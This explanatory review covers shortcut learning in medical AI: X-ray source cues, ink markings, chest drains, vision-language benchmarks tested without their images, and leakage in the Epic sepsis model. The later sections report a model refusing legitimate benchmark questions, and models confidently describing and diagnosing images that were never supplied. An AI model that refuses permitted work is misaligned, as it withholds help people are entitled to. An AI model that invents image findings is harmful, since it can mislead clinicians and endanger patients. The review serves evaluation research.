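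The team then trained the German–NIH network further on 80 COVID-19 images and 80 pneumonia images from sources it had not seen. Its accuracy on those sources improved, but all the new COVID-19 images came from one collection and all the new pneumonia images from another, so the network could have learned to recognise two more sources instead of the diseases. Saliency maps were inconclusive, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not shown that the network used medically relevant features.

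Cropping cannot remove the overall look of an image, because signs of disease are themselves patterns of contrast. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied contrast and sharpness, which depend on the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's software.

Their method checks a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it:

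1. They took 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings and randomly labelled half of them positive.
2. They changed the contrast, or the sharpness, of the positive half. A network trained to separate the halves could only learn that change, as there was no disease to detect.
3. They tested each of these "shortcut detectives" on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative patients had attended the same hospitals in the same months. The detectives scored between 0.47 and 0.56, close to guessing. After the team artificially added the cue to one class, they separated the classes perfectly.
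4. They ran the detectives on other COVID-19 datasets. An AUROC far from 0.5 meant that contrast or sharpness differed between patients with and without the disease.

COVIDx, a popular public dataset merged from several sources, failed the check. The sharpness detective reached 0.84 on it and the contrast detective 0.81, although neither had learned anything about COVID-19. Results on three datasets assembled by medical institutions ranged from 0.45 to 0.56.

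Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary COVID-19 classifiers on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford data, and tested both on those three datasets. The COVIDx model scored 1.00 on its own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 elsewhere, while the Henry Ford model scored 0.78 on its own and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. The usual test, on images from the model's own source, therefore strongly favored the model that did much worse at every new site. Contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole difference, because the sources merged into COVIDx may differ in many other ways.

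*Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) showed how much information about an image's source survives heavy editing. Dack and Dai used four public collections that researchers often train models on: ChestX-ray14 from the NIH, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and PadChest from Spain. They saved the images in the same size and format, then trained a network to identify which collection each image came from. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

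The network was 99.3% accurate when each image was cropped to the lungs and its top corners were blacked out, and 99.0% accurate when everything except the lungs, heart and nearby large vessels was removed. It was 88.6% accurate when given only the outlines of the organs. Randomly rearranging all the pixels in the cropped images destroyed every shape, but accuracy fell only to 63%, so the mix of brightness values alone reveals a good deal about the source.

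Cropping and masking therefore cannot reliably hide where an X-ray came from. A more direct remedy is to make the disease equally common in every source, as Zech and colleagues did in their balanced dataset, or to collect X-rays of patients with and without the disease at the same hospitals in the same period, as in the Henry Ford data.

### How many COVID-19 models had these weaknesses

Roberts and colleagues reviewed papers from January to early October 2020 that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. Their search returned 2,212 papers, of which they kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts and 319 after reading the full texts. They then excluded papers that didn't document their methods well enough to reproduce, which left 61, or 62 in the journal version of *Common pitfalls and recommendations*. They judged that none of the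 models was of potential clinical use.

Many of the 61 papers reviewed in the preprint used data that made shortcuts likely. In 16 of them, the comparison images came from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, so a model could do well by telling children from adults. Some developers used what the reviewers called "Frankenstein datasets", which were assembled from existing collections and released under new names. Developers who combined these could end up testing a model on images that were also in its training data.

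Testing was too weak to expose such problems. For 47 of the 61 models, the developers reported only internal validation. Another 13 papers reported external validation, but one of those tests used data from the training set.

The review established that almost no one had produced the evidence needed to rule out shortcuts, but it did not count the models that relied on them. The reviewers assessed papers without rerunning the models, and they also marked papers down for faults such as small samples and missing confidence intervals. Some of the 258 papers that failed the documentation check may describe sound models.

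The faulty models probably affected few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that it was "safe to assume that clinical use of these models is rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test and hospitals were wary of liability. There was evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

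### Audits since 2025

Newer network designs have not solved the problem of moving models between hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven designs on each of the four public collections and tested every model on all four. They used only back-to-front images to remove one known confounder. The table shows the AUROC of one design, DenseNet-161, averaged over five diseases and a "no finding" label.

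| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

The model trained on MIMIC-CXR did no better than guessing on any other collection. Thresholds also transferred badly when Rafferty and Rajan set them on each model's own collection and left them unchanged elsewhere, as a hospital might. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on ChestX-ray14 averaged 99.9% sensitivity and 0.1% specificity on MIMIC-CXR, so it flagged nearly every X-ray.

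The study concluded that the pairing of datasets mattered more than the network design, but its own figures suggest that the design, or chance, can also matter a great deal. When trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest, ResNet-101 scored 0.860 and DenseNet-161 scored 0.490. The study used a single random seed throughout, so the gap could reflect the kind of underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

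These losses are also harder to attribute to shortcuts than the earlier ones. Software had extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, using different methods for different collections, and two radiologists who checked a sample from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert disagreed with many of the labels. Some diseases were also very rare in the data. PadChest contributed only 48 images of collapsed lungs, about five of which would have been in the test set. A network could lose accuracy for any of these reasons without relying on a spurious cue.

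Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined a newer kind of system in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. MedCLIP learned from both X-rays and medical text, and its training data included several public collections. The researchers kept its image network fixed and trained simple classifiers on the output of successive layers to see where in the network MedCLIP's confidence arose.

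For collapsed lungs in the NIH images, the final classifier had an AUROC of 0.839 but was overconfident. Its AUROC was 0.840 among patients with a chest drain and 0.812 among those without one. Confidence for the different groups separated only in the later layers, where networks in earlier experiments had picked up localised cues such as an object in the picture.

This evidence is suggestive at most. The confidence measure records how far an estimate is from 50%, not which answer it favours, so it cannot show that a drain pushed the model towards diagnosing a collapsed lung. The drain labels were also unreliable. When the researchers looked at five images that stood out, three labelled as having no drain did contain one. The results give no reason to assume that larger, text-trained models are free of shortcuts, but they are much weaker evidence of a shortcut than a marker swap.

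### What a second hospital can and cannot prove

If a model performs clearly worse at a second hospital, that is reason enough not to use it there, whatever the cause, but developers can't tell from the drop alone what to fix. In the pneumonia and COVID-19 audits, researchers could identify shortcuts because they did more than compare hospitals. They also changed how common the disease was in each hospital's data or moved a marker from one image to another.

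A stable score is harder to interpret, because the second hospital may have too few cases to reveal a loss. In Indiana, the 95% confidence interval for the model trained on both other hospitals ran from 0.745 to 0.885, which includes both a severe and a modest loss. Even a large test can miss a cue linked to the disease at both sites. Zech and colleagues warned that a pneumonia model might learn to recognise portable scanners, which staff use for the sickest patients. They wrote that such a model "may even generalize well" and still have little clinical value.

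The Henry Ford model's scores barely changed across three outside datasets, which is good evidence that it did not depend on one hospital's markers or image processing. The scores are much weaker evidence that it ignored the patient's position or the projection, because these could be correlated with severe illness at all of those sites.

Adding more hospitals to an audit helps only if the link between the cue and the disease differs among them. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on portable scanners would learn more from one hospital that uses them for nearly everyone than from ten that reserve them for the very sick. If there is no such hospital, the auditor can test the model on portable scans alone and check whether it still distinguishes patients with pneumonia from those without it.

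## Experiments that change, balance or remove one input

Researchers can test whether a model uses a suspected cue by altering only that cue in a case. If the model's answer changes, the alteration caused the change. DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap worked this way, and newer tools such as *RoentMod* edit X-rays for a similar purpose.

Some cues are hard to edit. Researchers cannot easily make an X-ray look as if a different scanner had taken it, but they can choose test patients so that each scanner is equally common among the sick and the healthy. Recognizing the scanner then no longer helps a model predict who is sick. Researchers can also remove an input, such as the image that accompanies a question. If the model still answers correctly, it must be getting the answer from something else.

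### Ink beside harmless moles

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of whether the violet ink marks that dermatologists draw around suspicious moles affect a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. The network had been trained on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin growths.

The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink on the surrounding skin. They also cropped the photographs to remove the ink. The counts below follow from the percentages they reported.

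| Photographs | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. The moles were the same with and without ink, so differences between patients cannot explain the increase. The AUROC fell by only 0.047 because ink raised the scores of both harmless moles and melanomas. Most melanomas still ranked above most harmless moles, but many more harmless moles scored above the threshold.

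A test on an ordinary archive could miss this fault completely. The network classified 112 of the 130 lesions correctly when none were marked with ink. It would have classified 113 correctly if only the melanomas had been marked, and 71 if only the harmless moles had been.

The results on the cropped photographs are harder to interpret. The network did better on them than on photographs that had never contained ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It also removed some of the surrounding skin, and that skin may have caused false alarms too.

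The researchers suggested that ink had been more common in the melanoma photographs used for training. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a later network whose developers kept photographs with surgical markings. They thought the markings posed less risk in their data because every lesion needed removal and none was harmless, but they acknowledged that surgeons might mark thick melanomas differently.

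The harm the ink does in a clinic depends on how often staff apply it before taking the photograph. At the rates in this experiment, inking one harmless mole in ten would raise a clinic's false alarm rate from 16% to about 20%, and inking all of them would raise it to 54%.

### Matching patients with and without hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. Their image model detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. The same method also predicted all 19 other facts they tested, including the scanner model (1.00), whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79), and the patient's age and sex.

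Many of these facts were associated with fractures. Staff may send a patient who has just fallen to a different department and scanner than a patient with long-standing pain. A model that received only hospital process data, such as the scanner, department and order priority, predicted fractures better than the image model, with an AUROC of 0.89.

To find out what the image model was using, the team paired the 207 fracture images in the test set with the most similar images of patients without fractures. They repeated the test with progressively stricter definitions of "similar".

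| How the team chose images without fractures | AUROC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on all of these and on hospital process data | 0.52 |

With the strictest matching, the model did no better than guessing. Badgeley and colleagues concluded that it had predicted fractures indirectly, by inferring patient and hospital data from the image. Matching on age and sex alone, which researchers do more often, would not have revealed this. They also noted that the largest public medical image collections lacked the hospital process data needed for the full test.

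Matching may make the task harder even for a sound model, because the comparison patients then resemble people with fractures. In the same study, the team applied the test to a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, and its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Matching therefore does not necessarily reduce a good fracture detector's performance, although the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on.

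The two models differed in ways that could explain the result. Gale and colleagues cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and kept the crop at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Badgeley and colleagues shrank the whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have erased fine cracks. They had only 572 training images with fractures, and they chose a quick training method because they wanted to compare many models rather than build the best one. Their experiment shows that a model with little or no ability to see fractures can still reach 0.78, but it gives little evidence of how common such models are.

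They also simulated the double counting that DeGrave warned about, in which a doctor combines the model's output with facts the model has already used. A statistical method that treated the image score and the patient's traits as independent evidence had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the traits alone. A model that learned from both together, and so could allow for the overlap, reached 0.86. In this simulation, double counting therefore reduced the benefit of adding the image score but did not eliminate it.

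### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection. A radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then checked all the collapsed lung cases in the test set for drains.

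The AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill and a treated one is usually harmless.

This comparison is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the ink experiment because it involves different patients. Doctors may be more likely to insert a drain when a lung has collapsed badly, and a badly collapsed lung is easier to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' own results show that a model can perform worse on a difficult subgroup without using any shortcut. The Adelaide hip model, which had passed the matching test, found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

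*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of chest drains. Models that detect collapsed lungs had performed differently for men and women, and the proportion of patients with drains also differed by sex. The researchers tested whether drains explained the performance gap using CheXpert, Stanford's chest X-ray collection. The gap was statistically significant when drains were distributed as in the original data (p < 0.001), but not when the researchers balanced the data for drains (p > 0.1). They attributed a large part of the gap to the drain shortcut. The non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap disappeared, but it suggests that an apparent sex bias can come from a model's reliance on signs of treatment.

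Scores can also differ between demographic groups because the groups have different illnesses. To guard against this, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) used the same mix of findings and labels for every group when comparing scores.

The drain cue also matters for models trained on both images and text. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. These models can classify an X-ray without special training by comparing it with short phrases that name a disease or say that there are no findings. The team scored them on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher on images with drains than on images without. CXR-CLIP was the exception, but it performed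 poorly on another collection, where its AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

One of the six was MedCLIP, for which Pedersen and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This small gap is weak evidence that the drain hardly matters, because the team split the images both with and without a collapsed lung by whether the patient had a drain. Within each group, either every patient has a drain or none does, so the drain cannot help a model rank them. A model that used only the drain would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap.

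MedCLIP's scores in the two groups are therefore good evidence that it uses something besides drains. To measure how much it relies on drains, researchers would need to compare images of collapsed lungs without drains against images that show a drain but no collapsed lung, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer in both cases. The NIH test set appears to contain plenty of both, with 973 images of the first kind and 10,494 of the second. However, an automatic classifier produced the drain labels for the second kind, and those labels are unreliable.

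### Predicting beer and beans from a knee

In 2024, researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which an X-ray cannot show. They used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUROC as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

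For comparison, Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model, which was trained on NIH images, scored 0.750 on held-out images from the same source. The two scores alone do not show which target had a visible sign in the image.

The researchers did not attribute the beer result to chance. The X-rays came from several sites with different equipment, and people's diets presumably also differed between sites. Networks trained on the same images could also predict the year of the X-ray. Some of the signal may have come from the patients' bodies. Badgeley and colleagues' models could predict age, sex and body mass index from hip X-rays, and all three plausibly vary with beer drinking.

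Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that attempts to eliminate known cues were only marginally successful, because the models learned others instead. Developers who remove ink or markers from their training images need to test the new model from scratch, because it may have learned a cue that the old one ignored.

A network that can learn to recognise the year of an X-ray doesn't necessarily use the year when it is trained to find a disease. The study says its result "merely establishes potential". In the hip study, the fact that 19 variables were predictable likewise didn't show that the fracture model depended on them, but the matching experiment supplied that evidence.

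Researchers can also remove the genuine sign of disease and check that the model fails. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes a system that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, partly by measuring the space between the bones, which narrows as the disease progresses. When its developers withheld the evidence of narrowing, the share of grade 4 knees it graded correctly fell from 88% to 0%, and the share of grade 3 knees fell from 76% to 19%. Doctors use narrowing to define those grades, so the system should do worse without it. By contrast, Sourget and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which chest X-ray classifiers still performed well after researchers masked the lungs.

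### Questions about images that the model cannot see

General-purpose AI models now answer medical questions that combine text with images. Developers measure this ability with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. The simplest way to test whether a model uses the images is to remove them and ask the same questions.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did this with multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question has a short patient description and one or more images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

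| Model | NEJM with images | NEJM, text only | JAMA with images | JAMA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

GPT-5 lost only 3.7 points on the JAMA questions without the images, so a high JAMA score is poor evidence of skill at reading images. The small drop doesn't by itself show a shortcut, because a patient's history can legitimately point to the diagnosis, and clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged most JAMA questions to be answerable from the text.

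The team therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Many were little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, while random guessing among the five options would average 20%.

To find out where the extra correct answers came from, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without images, GPT-5's score fell as they replaced more options, reaching 20.0% when they replaced all four. With images, it rose to 90.9%, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out using the image. The original set of options must therefore have helped the model answer without images. The questions may have been in its training data, or it may have learned which answers tend to be correct when certain options appear together.

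In another test, researchers replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers took the drop as a sign that models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers, but acknowledged that the new images might be harder to read.

The same figures show that GPT-5 was using the images. If it had ignored them and repeated its original answers, it could have scored at most 16.7% on the altered questions, because 83.3% of those answers were now wrong. It must have changed its answer to fit the new image on at least about a third of the questions.

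Refusals complicate all of these comparisons. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, far below chance, because it often declined to answer. Declining is sensible when the image is missing, but the benchmark counts it as an error. Refusals can also lower scores when the inputs are complete. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 10 to 15 points below its predecessors on two medical benchmarks. With refusals excluded, it matched or beat every other model in the study. A before-and-after test needs to count refusals separately, or researchers may mistake caution for dependence on the missing input.

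### Image removal in 2026

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini on six benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. This average is hard to interpret because a model can keep much of its accuracy by guessing. On VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, guessing would be right about half the time. A model that scored 70% with images would therefore keep about 71% of its accuracy by guessing without them.

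Two of the medical benchmarks have five options per question, so random guessing gets about 20% right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on these two. The figures without images were calculated from the number of questions each model answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 |
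| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 |

All three models did much better than chance without images. By Asadi and colleagues' counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them, which contradicts their statement that the score without images was larger than the improvement from images for every model and benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images and the lowest without on both benchmarks, which suggests that a better model can also depend more on the image.

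The researchers then removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without its image. This left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full set but only 15.4% on those 240. On MedXpertQA-MM, its score fell from 65.5% on the full set to 41.1% on the remaining questions.

These drops overstate the problem. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right about 49% of the time, so the procedure would discard nearly half the questions in a sound benchmark. It also tends to discard easy questions and keep hard ones. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

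In their most striking experiment, they trained a language model that cannot process images, a small version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters. They used the public questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model outperformed all the leading image-language models they tested and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. The held-out questions contained the same patterns, so the model could score well using this shortcut, just as a model can score well on its home hospital's test by using a marker.

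The result also depends on how researchers remove the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it usually scored lower than when they left the image out without saying so. Benchmark designers often use this kind of instruction to find questions that models can answer from text alone, so they may miss some of these questions.

Another option is to supply a blank image. *OpenMedReason* (2026), which introduces a benchmark meant to require images, tested five models this way. Accuracy fell by roughly 25% for each, and scores for the quality of their written reasoning fell by 30–51%. The models could still recall general medical facts but could not connect them to the case, though they sometimes reached the right answer anyway.

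A small change in average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. If removing the images turned 300 correct answers into wrong ones and 250 wrong answers into correct ones, the net loss would be only 50 correct answers. *JMed48k* (2026) therefore sorts the answers to 2,579 illustrated Japanese medical licensing questions into four groups: correct both with and without the image, correct only with it, correct only without it, and wrong both times. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) finds the same problem when researchers add irrelevant text. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.5 points at any of four reasoning settings, even though individual answers flipped.

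### Replacing the correct answer

Questions without images can contain shortcuts too. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option in questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 questions. The medical facts had not changed, so a model that worked out the answer from them should have done about as well as before.

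| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 57 of 68 (83.8%) |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (95.6%) | 54 of 68 (79.4%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 (80.9%) | 29 of 68 (42.6%) |

All six models in the study did worse on the altered questions. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) cites a fall from 85.3% to 48.5% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models designed to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops.

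Bedi and colleagues took the drops as evidence of pattern matching. Another possibility is that the altered questions are harder for reasons unrelated to medicine. They require a model to reject every specific diagnosis or treatment on offer instead of recognising one good option. A model with sound medical knowledge might still choose the least bad option. No doctors took the altered test, so it is unclear how much a competent person's score would also drop. The estimates are also rough because the test had only 68 questions. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 percentage points.

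### When an image fails to upload

Most of these experiments create situations that may be rare in practice. Hospitals do not swap answer options when they use a model in patient care, and a model that can guess a benchmark answer from its wording may still read a real X-ray well. Missing images are an exception, because an upload can fail or a file can be lost in transfer between two programs.

Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Adding the kind of instructions that evaluators commonly use raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

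The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five types of image, including chest X-rays, heart tracings and photographs of skin, without supplying the images. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and responses without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but the model named diseases more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

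A patient could be harmed if nobody noticed the image was missing. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need to know how often images go missing in a working hospital, how the software around the model responds, and whether staff check the image before acting on the model's answer.

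## Sepsis predictors observed in hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when researchers at the University of Michigan published a large independent test of it in 2021. The model predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection.

About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Its early symptoms are vague, and doctors "still miss a lot of patients", intensive care doctor Tom Valley says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Pressing hospitals to act faster may reduce mortality less than that figure suggests.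 In late 2015 the federal government introduced SEP-1, a performance measure that rewards early sepsis treatment. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* found that short-term mortality among patients with suspected sepsis was 20.3% before the measure and 20.4% after it.

### How version 1 worked

Epic Systems' sepsis model runs inside the company's electronic record software, which more than half of US hospitals use. Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small during training, which limits overfitting. Epic built the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems.

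The inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses, procedures and medications. The medications include antibiotics, so a doctor who prescribes them for a suspected infection can raise the patient's score. The software updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold. Each hospital chooses its threshold, and Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8.

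Clinicians' decisions also shaped the label. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objects in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model in effect learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Patients whose sepsis nobody noticed would have counted as negative cases.

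*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell et al., 2019), an early study co-written by an Epic employee, tested the model on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. With sepsis defined by diagnosis codes, the model had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But it reached its alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn blood to measure lactate, a test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The delay is only weak evidence of leakage, because the model did not run in the emergency departments, where staff may have drawn many of those samples.

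### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. It defined sepsis by federal surveillance criteria, or by diagnosis codes accompanied by measurable signs of inflammation and organ damage. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

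The table shows the results at a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range. The counts are calculated from the study's totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Most of the 843 patients it correctly flagged had received antibiotics promptly anyway. An alert was most likely to help the 183 who had not, and there was one such patient for every 38 flagged stays.

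Epic disputed the findings in a statement to Healthcare IT News, reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. It also said they had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms for ordinary doctors and nurses. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

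A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more sepsis cases than the 67% it already missed. The AUROC would have stayed at 0.63 because it does not depend on a threshold. The 183 patients are a potential benefit, but whether they justify the other alerts depends on how much work each alert causes and whether staff begin to ignore the alerts.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from how sepsis was defined. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are an imprecise measure of sepsis because hospitals bill differently. Other tests that used diagnosis codes also gave figures above 0.63, including Bennett and colleagues' 0.73 and an AUROC of 0.83 at another hospital. These tests involved different patients, so they cannot show how much of the gap the definition explains.

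Singh also urged people not to mock Epic, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). He argued that Epic's models deserve extra scrutiny because Epic also controls the platform hospitals use to run other developers' models.

### Counting only the scores that came before an order

The 2021 study did not establish whether the model was detecting early illness or reacting to doctors' suspicions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) investigated this using 77,582 stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis.

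Four kinds of order suggest that a doctor has begun to suspect or treat sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test and a blood culture. In 85% of the cases studied, at least one of these came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Federal performance measures such as SEP-1 probably encourage this, since they reward hospitals for treating early.

The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy three times, using the highest score from each hospital stay up to a cut-off. They moved the cut-off earlier with each calculation.

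| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row includes scores from patients who already had sepsis, so it has little bearing on early warning. The second row uses the usual method of testing a sepsis model, and its result closely matches the one from 2021. The model did no better than guessing in the third row, which covers the period when a warning would be most informative to doctors.

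Label leakage is an obvious explanation, because the model received information about treatment and its accuracy disappeared once the researchers excluded scores from after treatment began. Kamran and colleagues also tested each kind of order separately. The AUROC was 0.61 when they counted only scores from before an order for fluids, but 0.53 when they counted only scores from before an order for a blood culture, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis. An earlier cut-off does not fully explain the lower figure, because antibiotic orders came even earlier (a median of 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria, compared with 46 for blood cultures) but using them as the cut-off reduced the AUROC less.

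Leakage is only part of the explanation, because an earlier cut-off also leaves any model with less information and a harder task. Patients who developed sepsis had a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. To measure the effect of earlier timing, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders.

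| Model | Before sepsis criteria | Before any of the four orders | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Comparison model without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

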